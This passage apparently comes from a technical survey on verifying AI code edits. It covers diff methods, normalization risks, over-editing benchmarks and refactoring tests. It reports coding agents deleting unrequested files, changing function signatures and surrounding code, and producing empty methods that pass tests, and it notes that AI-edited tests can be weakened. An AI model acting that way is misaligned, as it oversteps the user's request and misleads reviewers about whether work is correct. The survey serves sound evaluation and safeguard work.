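```

Suppose an AI indents the last line, the `return` statement, by four more spaces. In Python, indentation determines which statements belong to the loop, so the function now returns after the first rent. For rents of 1,200 and 900, it gives 1,200 instead of 2,100. An ordinary line diff marks one changed line, which a reviewer could easily mistake for tidying. A line diff set to ignore whitespace, a common option, shows no difference. A tree comparison shows that the `return` statement moved into the loop.

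Researchers now use structural comparison to check AI agents' edits. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark for changes that go beyond what a coding agent was asked to do, parses the agent's files and compares their imports, variables, classes and functions with those of a reference solution. If the agent had to write a function, the benchmark compares only the description at the top, because different code can be equally correct. If the agent had to move a function to another file, it compares the whole body, because moving code shouldn't alter it.

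*Rasoi* (Sahni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares versions at a larger scale. Its tool maps a program's main modules and their connections, and colors whatever an agent added, modified or removed. Twelve developers used it on their own projects for a week, and it helped them see whether changes had stayed within the scope they intended. They weren't given set tasks with planted errors, so the study can't show how many unwanted changes they missed. The map deliberately leaves out minor details, so it is better for finding an unexpected change to a payment module than a wrong number inside it.

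### Comparing what programs compute

Two programs can have different syntax trees and behave identically, or differ by one value that affects everything after it. *Identifying the Semantic and Textual Differences Between Two Versions of a Program* (Horwitz, 1990) therefore compares the values that each statement produces. A statement is a *semantic change* if it has no counterpart in the old version or might produce a different sequence of values, and a *textual change* if only its wording differs.

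Here is Horwitz's example, adapted to late fees:

```text
fee := 0
if late then fee := 60
total := fee
print total
```

| Rewrite | Semantic changes | Textual changes |
|---|---|---|
| Replace 60 with 67.50 | `fee := 67.50`, `total := fee`, `print total` | None |
| Move `fee := 0` into an `else` branch | `fee := 0` | None |
| Rename `fee` to `charge` | None | The three statements that use the name |

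In the first rewrite, a line diff would mark only the line with the new figure, although the printed total also changes. In the second, `fee := 0` runs only when the payment is on time, but the total is the same as before in every case.

Horwitz's method represents both programs as graphs. One kind of edge links a statement that sets a variable to the statements that use it, and another links a condition to the statements it controls. The method first groups all statements by the kind of operation they perform. It then splits any group whose members depend on statements from different groups, until no more splits are possible. Two statements still in the same group are certain to behave alike.

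Statements in different groups may also behave the same. If an AI rewrites `2 * rent` as `rent + rent`, the method reports a semantic change because the operations differ. Any method that catches every change in behavior will also raise some false alarms, because no program can decide in every case whether two programs behave the same.

Horwitz's definition of "behave alike" counts a statement as unchanged even if an endless loop keeps the program from reaching it, provided the statement would otherwise have produced the same values. If an AI adds such a loop before `print total`, the method reports the loop but not the print statement. A checker that looked only for reported changes to the print statement would therefore accept a program that never prints the total.

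The larger problem is how little of a programming language these methods can handle. Horwitz's method handled a small language without procedures, pointers or arrays, and Horwitz expected to extend it soon to something close to Pascal. Sixteen years later, Kim and Notkin left methods based on these graphs out of their comparison because they found that the methods still worked only on a limited subset of C.

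*Semantic Diff* (Jackson and Ladd, 1994) describes a coarser comparison, which takes one procedure at a time and checks which outputs depend on which inputs. Suppose a procedure calculates the late fee from the rent. Renaming a variable inside it doesn't change the dependences, so it causes no false alarm. If an AI makes the fee also depend on the deposit, the comparison reports the change. But if the AI raises the fee from 5% to 50% of the rent, a comparison of those dependences misses the change, because the fee still depends only on the rent.

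A rewrite can also fit a recognized refactoring pattern and still change behavior. *SemaDiff* (Ayub, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an Apache project. A Java method copied an array into a new list and returned the list. A programmer shortened it to a single line, `return Arrays.asList(tokens);`, which looks equivalent. But code that adds an item to the returned list now crashes, and code that replaces an item in the list also changes the original array.

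Ayub and colleagues' tool has a language model write tests, runs them on both versions of the code and compares the results. For about 76 percent of 183 sets of changes to Java projects, it correctly identified whether behavior had changed. Every change it reported was real, so all its errors were missed changes, which are the worse kind for anyone relying on it to confirm that a rewrite is safe.

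### Choosing a normalization

Most of these methods discard something before they compare. A normalization makes that choice explicit, but any change it removes becomes invisible.

There are good reasons to accept that risk. In Rahman and colleagues' data, 18.8 percent of the edits that altered a line's content changed only its whitespace. In one case, somebody restyled the AI agent Devin's code so it would pass a project's automatic checks. A line-based comparison found 128 modified lines, while a structural comparison found 17 changes.

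But the structural count leaves out changes to names and values as well as formatting. Rahman and colleagues give the example of a function that multiplies a price by 0.9. Changing 0.9 to 0.8 doubles the discount but isn't counted, because the tree keeps its shape. This definition is reasonable for studying how code evolves, but using it to check a rewrite would miss changes to any number in the program.

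Each common normalization is safe in some places and can hide a real change in others:

| Difference ignored | Usually safe | Real change it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Upper and lower case | Web domain names | "5 MW" (megawatts) becomes "5 mW" (milliwatts) |
| Amount of whitespace | Ordinary prose | A Python statement moves into a loop |
| All whitespace | Comparing long account numbers | "not able" becomes "notable" |
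| Number format | Amounts of money, if the currency and decimal mark are known | Software version 3.10 becomes 3.1 |
| Order | Named settings in a JSON file | A backup server moves ahead of the main one in a list that a program tries from the top |

A comparison can also ignore small differences between numbers by rounding. The wrong electricity total in Wu and Wu's task was about 3 percent above the right one, so a comparison that allowed a 5 percent difference would treat the error and its correction as the same number.

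A normalization that works for one purpose can fail for another. *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) removes comments and formatting before calculating excess edit distance, a measure of how much more code an AI changes than a repair needs. This keeps the measure focused on code, but a checker that removed comments too would not detect that an AI had deleted a copyright notice or a warning to the next programmer.

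*Illuminating LLM Coding Agents* (2025) describes a riskier method, used in a tool that helps experts follow how an AI agent revises a program. The experts said many of the differences between versions were cosmetic, so the tool removes every call to `print`, among other things, before comparing syntax trees. That makes sense if the program prints only progress messages. But if its job is to print a landlord's monthly statement, two versions that print different statements could get a perfect similarity score.

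The choice of which differences to ignore, like Knight's choice of significant properties, depends on who or what will use the result. The checker should ignore a difference only if every reader and program that uses the file treats the two forms alike. This may mean ignoring the order of named settings but not the order of items in a list. It also helps to test a normalization on a pair that must stay different, such as 3.10 and 3.1, before relying on it.

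A checker can reduce the remaining risk by running the strict comparison first and recording which rule it used to dismiss each difference. For the settings file, the record would list one changed value and a new key order. A reviewer who knows that some program reads the file from top to bottom could then object to the new order.

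## Code edits that go further than the request

Comparing two versions of a program shows what an AI changed, but not which changes the request needed. Suppose a landlord's program charges late fees a day early because one line uses `>=` instead of `>`. One AI corrects the operator. Another corrects it and also adds checks for invalid dates, renames two variables and adds logging. Both programs now charge the fee on the right day, but the second AI has *over-edited*, meaning it did the task correctly while changing more than it needed to.

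It is hard to tell how much of the fix for an ordinary bug was unnecessary, because nobody knows how small the fix could have been. Zhu and colleagues avoided this problem by inserting the bugs themselves.

### Bugs with a known fix

The researchers took 400 Python functions from BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks with reference solutions and tests, and used a program to damage each function in one or two places. The program might change `<` to `<=`, for example, or shift a list index by one. They kept a damaged function only if it failed its tests, so undoing the damage is always a working fix. That fix changes a single token (a name, number, operator or punctuation mark) in half the tasks, and it never affects more than two lines.

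One function had an off-by-one error on a single line. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, which checked the inputs, converted data types, handled missing values and resampled a curve. The one-line fix passes the same five tests, so none of them required the extra code. The researchers gave the same function to 20 models, five times each. Among the models that passed the tests every time, each model's median number of inserted lines ranged from 2 to 60.

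To measure the excess, let C be the damaged function, G the function with the damage undone, and M the model's repair. The *excess edit distance* is

E = d(M, C) − d(G, C),

where d is the smallest number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one version into the other, divided by the number of tokens in the longer version. Suppose C has 100 tokens and the known fix replaces one of them, so that d(G, C) = 1/100 = 0.01:

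| Repair | Tokens in M | Token edits | d(M, C) | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known fix only | 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Known fix, plus a 25-token check | 125 | 26 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Known fix, plus 300 tokens of validation | 400 | 301 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Known fix, plus a late fee raised from 5% to 50% | 100 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The last repair is the most harmful, but its E is close to zero. If no test covers the fee, it would count as excellent. E measures how much unnecessary change a reviewer has to read, not whether the change does damage.

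The researchers calculate E only for repairs that pass the tests. Otherwise a model could get a low E by returning the damaged function unchanged.

E agrees well with developers' judgments of repairs. Three developers compared 100 pairs of working repairs without knowing which models had written them. Where a majority preferred one repair, E's ranking matched theirs 94.8 percent of the time on ease of review and 96.9 percent on faithfulness to the original.

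A high E could also come from a different fix that is as good as the known one. To see how often this happens, one annotator examined 100 working repairs with a high E and judged that 79 contained unnecessary edits, 17 were valid alternatives and 4 were unclear. Excluding the unclear cases, 82.3 percent of the large edits were unnecessary. So a checker that rejected every large edit would be wrong about one time in six, even on bugs chosen because they have a tiny fix.

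### What the extra code does

The researchers had GPT-5.5 classify 530 working repairs that had an E of at least 0.5, and each repair could get more than one label. About 64 percent added broad checks or fallbacks, and 63 percent solved the task from scratch instead of patching the existing solution. About 35 percent changed the function's outputs or side effects.

That last group matters most for preservation because these repairs pass the tests but still change what the program does. One damaged function was supposed to record processor usage, writing each measurement on its own line. GPT-5.5 fixed the bugs but also made the function collect the measurements and write them as a single list, which could break any program that reads the file line by line. The 35 percent figure is rough because five models that labeled the same sample agreed only moderately on this category.

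### Differences between models

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) measures over-editing in lines instead of tokens, using bugs that language models planted. *Precision* is the share of edited lines that the fix needed, and *recall* is the share of bugs fixed. A model that edits eight lines to fix two one-line bugs has 100 percent recall and 25 percent precision. On single-line bugs, GPT-5.1-Codex passed the tests 76.1 percent of the time with a precision of 39.7 percent, although the prompt asked for minimal edits.

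Both studies tested several newer models, including the three below. The first two columns of figures come from Zhu and colleagues' functions, with a plain request to fix the bug and without extended reasoning. The last two come from a harder part of the debugging benchmark, where bugs can cover several lines:

| Model | Tests passed, BigCodeBench functions | Average E | Tests passed, multi-line bugs | Precision |
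|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.8% | 0.070 | 75.8% | 77.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.0% | 0.129 | 85.1% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.8% | 0.299 | 84.3% | 60.9% |

GPT-5.5 over-edited the most of the three models in both studies. It passed fewer tests than Opus 4.7 in one study and more in the other, so over-editing isn't simply a sign of weak coding ability. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest pass rate on the multi-line bugs and tied for the highest precision, which suggests a model can achieve both.

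Extended reasoning doesn't reliably help. With the plain request, it slightly reduced E for most of the models that Zhu and colleagues compared, but slightly increased it for Opus 4.7. It also made GPT-5.5's repairs more complex. Larger models don't reliably have a lower E either. In the Qwen2.5-Coder family, they generally passed more tests, but average E rose from 0.108 at 14 billion parameters to 0.127 at 32 billion.

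Giving models more attempts doesn't solve the problem. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* allowed models up to three attempts, with test results after each. They passed more tests, but their precision mostly stayed the same or fell. This isn't surprising, since ordinary tests can detect wrong code but not an edit that is too large.

### Asking for a smaller edit

In Zhu and colleagues' study, the plain request ended with "Fix and complete my function." A second version added "but keep as much of the original code as possible". The addition reduced E in all 50 combinations of model and settings, from an average of 0.195 to 0.131. The share of repairs that passed the tests rose by an average of 2.3 percentage points.

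The word "complete" complicates this comparison because a model could reasonably read it as an invitation to add whatever the function seems to lack. The plain request also doesn't ask the model to leave anything alone. The 0.131 is therefore the better measure of how far models fall short when a user asks them to preserve code, and it is still about two thirds of the original figure.

The pass rate may also have risen partly because of the benchmark's design. Apart from the planted bugs, every function is a correct reference solution, so telling a model to keep the rest of the code is always good advice. In a program with several faults, the same instruction could discourage the model from fixing one that the user hasn't noticed.

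The researchers tried alternative wordings only on Qwen3-14B, and stricter wording had a larger effect. The model's average E was 0.123 with the plain request and 0.074 with the added words. When they told it to change no more than three lines, E fell to 0.024 and the pass rate was 79.3 percent, compared with 80.3 percent with the added words. A user who knows that a fix should be small can therefore get a smaller edit by setting a line limit, much like the size limit in an edit contract.

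### Training models to edit less

Part of the problem may come from how developers train these models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. If the score depends only on passing the tests, keeping the original code does not raise it.

In *QiMeng-PRepair*, Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to repair code in Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Before training, 36.7 percent of its repairs passed the tests with an edit no larger than the reference fix. After training that rewarded only correctness, this share fell to 8.5 percent, even though the overall pass rate rose from 57.4 to 68.4 percent.

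They then added a penalty for large edits, comparing each correct attempt with the model's other correct attempts at the same bug. The penalty applies only when enough attempts are correct, so that the model doesn't learn to make small edits that fail. With this reward, 68.7 percent of repairs passed, and nearly all of those were as small as the reference fix. The training and test problems came from the same collection, so performance on unfamiliar Verilog could be worse.

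One of their Python examples shows how over-editing can introduce errors. A function was supposed to round halves away from zero, so that 14.5 becomes 15 and −14.5 becomes −15, but it rounded both the wrong way. The model trained only for correctness rewrote the whole function and still rounded −14.5 to −14. The model trained with the penalty changed two lines and got both right.

Zhu and colleagues compared several ways of teaching a small Qwen3 model to make minimal repairs. They tested each version on the kinds of bug it had trained on and on unfamiliar kinds. The last column gives the change, in percentage points, on a separate test of general coding ability:

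| Training method | Familiar bugs fixed | Unfamiliar bugs fixed | E on unfamiliar bugs | General coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the known fixes | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | −14.9 |
| Imitate the model's own smallest working repairs | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | −6.9 |
| Learn to prefer small working repairs to large ones | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | −4.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | +0.6 |

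Imitating the known fixes taught the model to undo particular kinds of damage, but this helped little with new kinds. The negative E means its successful repairs were, on average, slightly smaller than the known fix. That could happen if a function has two planted bugs, the tests detect only one, and the model leaves the other in place.

In the reinforcement learning, a working repair scored 0.1 − E and a failed one scored −0.2. A working repair with an E of 0.4 therefore scored −0.3, which is worse than failing to fix the bug. Few users would agree with that ranking, but it didn't make the model fail more often. In a version of the experiment with one bug per function, the model fixed 74.5 percent of bugs before training and 75.3 percent after, while E fell from 0.089 to 0.024.

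The gains were smaller on real bugs. On Defects4J, a collection of bugs from Java projects, reinforcement learning reduced a 14-billion-parameter model's average edit from 40.3 to 34.5 tokens. The model still fixed about 15 percent of the bugs.

Imitation can work better than the table suggests. *PAFT* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gave extra weight during training to the tokens that a correct fix copies from the buggy code. One test bug required changing `break` to `continue`, so that a loop would skip one item instead of stopping. After standard training, a model made this change but also added an unnecessary check for empty text. After PAFT, it changed only that word.

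PAFT fixed a larger share of bugs than standard imitation, by up to 65.6 percent in relative terms, and its average edit was up to 32.6 percent smaller. It also changes the order of the training examples and the text the model learns from, so the extra weight may not explain the whole improvement.

### Agents working on whole projects

An AI agent that can open files and run commands may also change things far from the code it is working on. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* compares syntax trees to find changes to a function's signature (its name and inputs), its description or code, and the code around it. It also compares files in the rest of the project before and after the run to find any that the agent created, altered or deleted without being asked. It ignores temporary files that the agent cleaned up.

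These are some of the results for tasks in which an agent had to write the missing code of a function:

| Agent software | Model | "Body change" | Signature changed | Surrounding code changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | GPT-5 | 59.3% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| smolagents | GPT-5 | 50.5% | 0.2% | 4.0% |
| Agno | GPT-5 | 31.0% | 0.2% | 15.5% |
| smolagents | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22.0% | 1.0% | 21.5% |
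| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

Body change varies widely, and the three rows for GPT-5 show that the agent software matters as well as the model. The researchers ran Claude Code with only one model, so its low figure could be due to either the software or the model.

However, a "body change" is milder than it sounds for these tasks, because the benchmark compares only the function's description. OpenHands with GPT-5 rewrote that description in most runs but almost never touched the surrounding code. Smolagents with Qwen3-Coder had a much lower body-change rate, but it altered surrounding code in more than a fifth of runs, which is more likely to break something.

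Rewording a function's description normally doesn't change what the program does, but it is still a collateral change and can mislead the next programmer about what the function is for. A changed signature can do more damage. In one example, GPT-5 in Agno changed `fib(cv=1, lv=0)` to `fib(cv=None, lv=None)` while completing a function. The call `fib(lv=5)` returns 6 in the original project but 1 in the agent's version.

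In tasks that move a function to another file, where changes to the function's code also count as going beyond the request, OpenHands with GPT-5 changed the function in 76 percent of runs. The published average for file tasks is 38 percent because half of those tasks delete files, so there is no function to move. By the same arithmetic, Claude Code's published average of 30 percent implies that it changed the function in about 60 percent of moves. Only OpenHands with GPT-5 had a higher rate, so Claude Code's advantage in writing functions doesn't carry over to moving them. Some of these changes may be necessary, since a moved function may have to refer differently to code in its original file.

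The clearest harm occurred in a task to delete a single misplaced file. Smolagents with GPT-5 deleted at least one file it shouldn't have in 92 percent of 50 runs. Someone who checked only body change would miss these deletions.

### Giving agents narrower tools

The researchers behind *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* attribute much of the difference between agents to their tools. An agent that edits by overwriting a whole file can alter anything in it. Their remedy, CODE-KIT, offers five narrower tools, including one that replaces the code of a single function. For each task, a language model selects the tools and written rules that apply. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average rate across eleven kinds of misbehavior was:

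| Arrangement | smolagents | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| Agent as supplied | 12.8% | 18.2% |
| Written rules only | 13.0% | 17.0% |
| All five tools | 10.5% | 15.8% |
| CODE-KIT | 6.1% | 12.3% |

Written rules alone had little effect, unlike the words that Zhu and colleagues added. One likely reason is that the added words made one demand about one function, while the rules covered a dozen aspects of an agent's work.

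CODE-KIT's averages give a reworded description the same weight as a deleted file. They also count reading the wrong files, which doesn't change the program but accounts for more than two fifths of the improvement in smolagents. Body changes in smolagents fell from 11.9 to 0.3 percent, partly because the tool for writing functions automatically keeps the existing description. This protects descriptions well, but unrequested deletions fell only from 3.3 to 2.5 percent.

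In OpenHands, body changes fell from 16.9 to 10.7 percent. The agent could bypass the narrower tools because it still had its ordinary editor and command line.

### When a larger edit is better

There is little evidence that models' unrequested edits often fix real problems. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* examined a sample of repairs that fixed every planted bug but had imperfect precision. Of these, 66.8 percent altered code that was already correct, and only 1.9 percent had low precision because they fixed genuine bugs in the benchmark's reference solutions. A developer might still welcome some extra code. If tenants type dates into the landlord's program, a check for invalid dates could prevent a crash that no test covers. An AI that notices the missing check can make the small fix and suggest the check separately, which lets the developer decide.

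Other requests need changes in many parts of the code. Suppose the landlord's program stores every amount as a whole number, and the late fee rises to 67.50. Storing the new fee correctly may require changes wherever the program saves, adds or prints an amount. Those changes are part of what the request requires, and an AI that made the smallest possible edit could leave the program inconsistent.

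Zhu and colleagues exclude such cases, along with new features and deliberate restructuring. Their main results come from Python functions averaging about ten lines, so they don't show how much models over-edit in large projects.

Length also affects the measure. The 25-token check that gives an E of 0.20 in a 100-token function would give about 0.02 in a 1,000-token function, even though a reviewer has the same check to read. Ke and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their measure, which treats one changed line out of three the same as ten out of thirty. Anyone using these measures to compare repairs of different lengths should also report the number of changed lines.

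## Using tests to check that refactored code behaves the same

Refactoring changes a program's structure on purpose, so the size of the edit doesn't show whether it was safe. Programmers usually rely on tests, which run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Suppose an online shop charges 5 for shipping, or nothing on orders of 50 or more:

```python
def shipping(total):
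    if total >= 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

Someone asks an AI to simplify this function without changing its behavior, and the AI returns:

```python
def shipping(total):
    return 0 if total > 50 else 5
```

The shop has two tests, for orders of 20 and 80. Both versions charge 5 for shipping on an order of 20 and nothing on an order of 80, so the rewrite passes. But a customer who spends exactly 50 now has to pay for shipping.

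### Choosing what counts as behavior

An AI could get every fee right and still change something that other people or programs depend on:

| Aspect of behavior | What the AI might change | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions | A total entered as text gives a fee of 5 instead of an error | A checkout page that asks the customer to try again after an error |
| Side effects | The function writes each customer's total to a log | Whoever is responsible for customers' privacy |
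| Timing | The function fetches the threshold from a database on every call | Customers on a busy day |
| Public interface | The input `total` becomes `amount` | Other code that calls `shipping(total=80)` |

The request determines which of these changes are collateral. Someone who asks for faster code, for example, wants the timing to change. The user has to decide which ones are collateral before anyone writes the tests, because a test that compares only fees will miss all four.

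In *Refactoring Object-Oriented Frameworks*, Opdyke (1992) said that a refactoring preserves behavior if the whole program gives the same outputs for the same inputs before and after the change. Anything inside the program may change as long as this holds. Opdyke excluded programs that depend on how the computer lays out objects in memory, because moving a variable from one class to another can change the layout.

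### Preconditions that make a refactoring safe

Opdyke's thesis defines 26 basic refactorings, such as renaming a function or moving a variable, and gives *preconditions* for each. If the preconditions hold, the refactoring preserves behavior. A tool can check them before editing and leave the code unchanged if one fails.

Here is Opdyke's example of an unsafe renaming, adapted to the shop. A gift order is a kind of order, so it inherits the function `fee` unless it defines its own:

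```java
class Order {
    int fee() { return 5; }
}
class GiftOrder extends Order {
    int wrapping() { return 2; }
    int total(int goods) { return goods + fee(); }
}
```

Suppose a programmer renames `wrapping` to `fee`. The program still compiles, but `total` now uses the new `fee` in `GiftOrder` instead of the inherited one. The total for goods costing 20 falls from 25 to 22. Opdyke's preconditions would have prevented this:

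| Precondition for renaming `wrapping` to `fee` | Result |
|---|---|
| `GiftOrder` doesn't already define a function called `fee` | Holds |
| No subclass of `GiftOrder` defines one | Holds |
| The renamed function has the same input and output types as the inherited `fee` | Holds |
| Either nothing uses the inherited `fee` on gift orders, or the two functions are equivalent | Fails |

The last precondition is the hardest to check, because it depends on what the functions do. Opdyke acknowledges that no tool can check some preconditions in every case, and offers cautious methods for some of these. A tool that uses these methods will sometimes reject a safe refactoring.

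### Why refactoring tools still break code

Programming environments such as Eclipse and IntelliJ IDEA have menu commands that rename, move and extract code according to fixed rules. These commands can still change the code's behavior. Gheyi, Ribeiro and Oliveira explain in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Small Language Models in Detecting Refactoring Bugs* (2025) that most tools check only some of the necessary preconditions, because it is hard to work out the full set for a real programming language.

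In one example, class C extends class B, which extends class A. A method in B calls `super.k()`, which runs the `k` in the class above, A, and returns 10. Eclipse moves the method down into C without adjusting the call. The class above C is B, whose `k` returns 20, so the program prints 20 instead of 10.

*Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026) describes a similar fault in IntelliJ IDEA. The original code read the first item of a list only after checking that this was safe. The tool moved the check into a new method that took the item as an input. Java evaluates a method's inputs before running the method, so the program now read the item before the check and crashed. Even experienced IntelliJ developers didn't understand the problem from the initial bug report.

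More preconditions would prevent such faults but could also block useful refactorings. Gheyi and colleagues describe a case where Eclipse warned against moving a duplicated method into a shared parent class, although the move was harmless. Eclipse's developers later removed the warning.

### Generating tests for each refactoring

In 2010, Soares, Gheyi and colleagues, in *Making Program Refactoring Safer*, presented SafeRefactor, a tool that tests the result of a refactoring instead of trying to check every precondition. It works in four steps:

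1. Compile the new version and report any errors.
2. Find the methods whose signatures are the same in both versions, including their names, input types and return types.
3. Generate random tests for those methods, for two seconds by default.
4. Run the tests on both versions and report any difference.

The original program's behavior determines the expected test results. In one example, a refactoring tool moved a method into a parent class, which made the method call a different version of another method. SafeRefactor generated 78 tests, and 64 of them passed on the original program but failed on the refactored one.

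In a dissertation on SafeRefactor, Soares (2010) tried the tool on 16 refactorings known to change behavior, and it detected all of them. Soares also ran it on seven refactorings of real Java programs, where the developers had already used refactoring tools and unit tests to preserve behavior. SafeRefactor still found a change in behavior in one of them, a refactoring of the 23,000-line program JHotDraw.

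In *Automated Behavioral Testing of Refactoring Engines*, Soares, Gheyi and Massoni then used SafeRefactor to test the refactoring tools themselves. They generated large numbers of small Java programs and applied 29 refactorings from Eclipse, NetBeans and the research tool JRRT. Across 153,444 transformations, they found 57 bugs that stopped programs from compiling and 63 that changed behavior. These were old versions of the tools, but *Bugs in the Shadows* (2025) cites later work that found 130 previously unknown bugs in the then-latest versions of Eclipse, NetBeans and IntelliJ IDEA.

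JRRT's developers rejected four of the bug reports because they disagreed with Soares and colleagues, who treat every public method as one that somebody might call, about what counts as behavior. The developers count only the calls that the program and its existing tests make. The broader definition makes sense for a library with unknown users, but the narrower one may be enough for a finished program that nobody else builds on.

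SafeRefactor compares only methods that keep their signatures. If an AI renames `shipping` to `delivery_fee`, the tool tests that method only if another method that kept its signature calls it. The tool's random inputs could also easily miss an order of exactly 50.

### Testing a rewrite

Anyone checking an AI's refactoring should run the existing tests before the AI edits the code. A test that already fails at that point can't show that the AI broke something.

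The next step is to add *characterization tests*, a term from Michael Feathers's 2004 book on legacy code. They record what the code does now, whether or not that behavior is correct. To write one, a programmer runs the original code on some input and uses the result as the expected answer. For `shipping`, the most useful inputs are close to the threshold, where 49.99 gives 5 and 50 gives 0. A test with the text "50" would record that the function raises an error.

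*Managing the Stochastic* (2025) proposes that characterization tests should cover enough of the program's lines, branches and critical paths before refactoring starts. This is a sensible minimum, but coverage shows only that the tests ran the code. The tests at 20 and 80 run every line and both branches of `shipping` but still miss the AI's mistake.

*Mutation testing* is a better measure of how much the tests can detect. A tool makes small deliberate changes to the original, much as Zhu and colleagues did to plant their bugs, and runs the tests on each altered version. If the tests still pass, they have missed that change:

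| Change to `shipping` | Tests at 20 and 80 | With a test at 50 | With tests at 49.99 and 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `return 0` becomes `return 1` | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| `return 5` becomes `return 6` | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| `>=` becomes `<` | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| `>=` becomes `>` | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| 50 becomes 51 | Missed | Detected | Detected |
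| 50 becomes 49 | Missed | Missed | Detected |

The two original tests detect half of the changes, and the missed ones include the AI's actual mistake. Tests can miss a change because they never run the altered code, or because they run it but pass on both versions. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored* (2026) separates these cases when it evaluates tests. The first case requires a test that runs the altered code, while the second requires a better input or a stricter comparison in an existing test.

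A perfect score isn't always possible. If the shop accepts only whole amounts, changing `total >= 50` to `total > 49` has no effect, so no test can detect it.

In a large project, running every test after each rewrite may take too long. *Test selection* records which functions each test runs, then chooses the tests that reach the changed code. For `shipping`, that would include any checkout or invoice tests that call it indirectly. Selection can miss less direct links, such as a shared settings file, so it is safer to run the full set before accepting the rewrite.

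The tests also need to be protected from changes by the AI. If it can change the expected fee at 50 from 0 to 5, its mistaken rewrite will pass. An AI that regenerates the tests may also weaken them. *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution* (2026) asked language models for new tests after edits that preserved a program's behavior. On average, the models discarded 10.9 existing tests and wrote 11.8 new ones, and the new sets covered less of the code.

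A checker can prevent this by running the tests from a copy that the AI can't edit. If the user asked to rename a function, the tests must use the new name, so the edit contract can allow that change while protecting the tests' inputs and expected results.

### How well AI systems refactor code

Xu, Yang and Chen (2026) collected 1,099 refactorings that developers had made in 18 Java projects for *SWE-Refactor*. They asked language models to perform the same refactorings, then compiled the results and ran each project's tests. A separate program checked that the requested refactoring was present, so a model could not pass by leaving the code unchanged.

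DeepSeek-V3 did best of the nine models in the main comparison. Its code compiled and passed the tests in 554 cases, but only 457 of those (41.6 percent of all tasks) also contained the requested refactoring. In a separate experiment, an AI workflow sometimes produced empty methods that passed the tests. Xu and colleagues had already excluded refactorings whose code no test ran, so a test can evidently run code without adequately checking what it does.

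The coding agent GPT-5.1-Codex succeeded on 151 of a sample of 200 tasks. It completed 82.6 percent of single refactorings, such as moving a method, but only 39 percent (13 of 33) of those that combined two, such as moving and renaming a method. Most failures came from doing only part of the request or making a different change, so the low combined rate doesn't mean that the agent usually broke the program.

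Thillen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *CodeTaste*, tested much larger refactorings. Their 100 tasks come from 87 projects in six programming languages, and the developers' own versions changed an average of 92 files. For each task, the researchers had an AI write rules that describe code patterns the refactoring should add or remove. An agent's score is the share of rules it satisfies, or zero if the tests show a major regression. With detailed instructions, the averages were:

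| Version of the code | Rules satisfied | Tasks that pass the tests | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 89.0% | 76.0% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 70.4% | 47.0% | 34.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67.0% | 43.0% | 32.1% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 62.8% | 49.0% | 30.5% |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 36.4% | 30.0% | 10.7% |
| Original, unchanged | 0% | 100% | 0% |

GPT-5.2 followed most of the instructions but failed the tests in about a quarter of the tasks. The researchers say it did better than Sonnet 4.5 because it made individual changes, while Sonnet 4.5 ran search-and-replace commands across whole projects. Sonnet 4.5 ran the tests more often, so access to tests doesn't make up for careless editing.

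Thillen and colleagues also gave the agents instructions that named only an area to improve. GPT-5.2 then passed the tests in 87 percent of tasks, but its score fell to 7.9 percent. It had edited about a third as many lines, which gave it fewer chances to break something. The pass rate alone would have made the less useful refactorings look better.

*RefactorAssist* (Cordeiro, Noei and Zou, 2026) studied smaller refactorings, each limited to one method or class, in ten Java projects, using older models that included GPT-4o and StarCoder2. Typically, about one refactoring in four failed to compile or failed a test on the first attempt. In a sample of 300 failures, 24.3 percent came from misunderstanding or inventing the surrounding code, 15.3 percent from incorrect or inconsistent renaming, and 13.7 percent from adding functions or variables that nobody requested.

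The system first repairs simple errors without a language model, for example by restoring deleted imports and adding missing brackets. This raised StarCoder2's pass rate from 68.4 to 80.3 percent. StarCoder2 then tried to fix the remaining failures for up to ten rounds, using explanations generated by a language model, which raised the rate to 93.4 percent. The same tests guided the repairs and measured their success, so some repairs may have passed without restoring the original behavior. A second set of tests, not used during repair, would give a more reliable figure.

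Refactoring can go better on small, self-contained code. In *From Human to Machine Refactoring*, Midolo, Tramontana and Di Penta (2026) had GPT-4o-mini refactor 100 Python classes ten times each and found that it generally preserved their behavior.

Updating old code is a harder case. *When Modernization Breaks Working Code* (2026) gave models PHP files that looked outdated, many of which needed no change to keep working. Unchanged, 83 files counted as compatible. No model produced more than 59 compatible files after modernizing them, and most of the losses were in files that had needed no change. Users who want old code to keep working should therefore test it in the new environment before asking an AI to modernize it.

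These pass rates describe only the behavior the tests cover. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) recommends saying so when reporting them, because comparing versions of the code on additional inputs can reveal differences that existing tests miss.

### When the tests are unreliable, mistaken or missing

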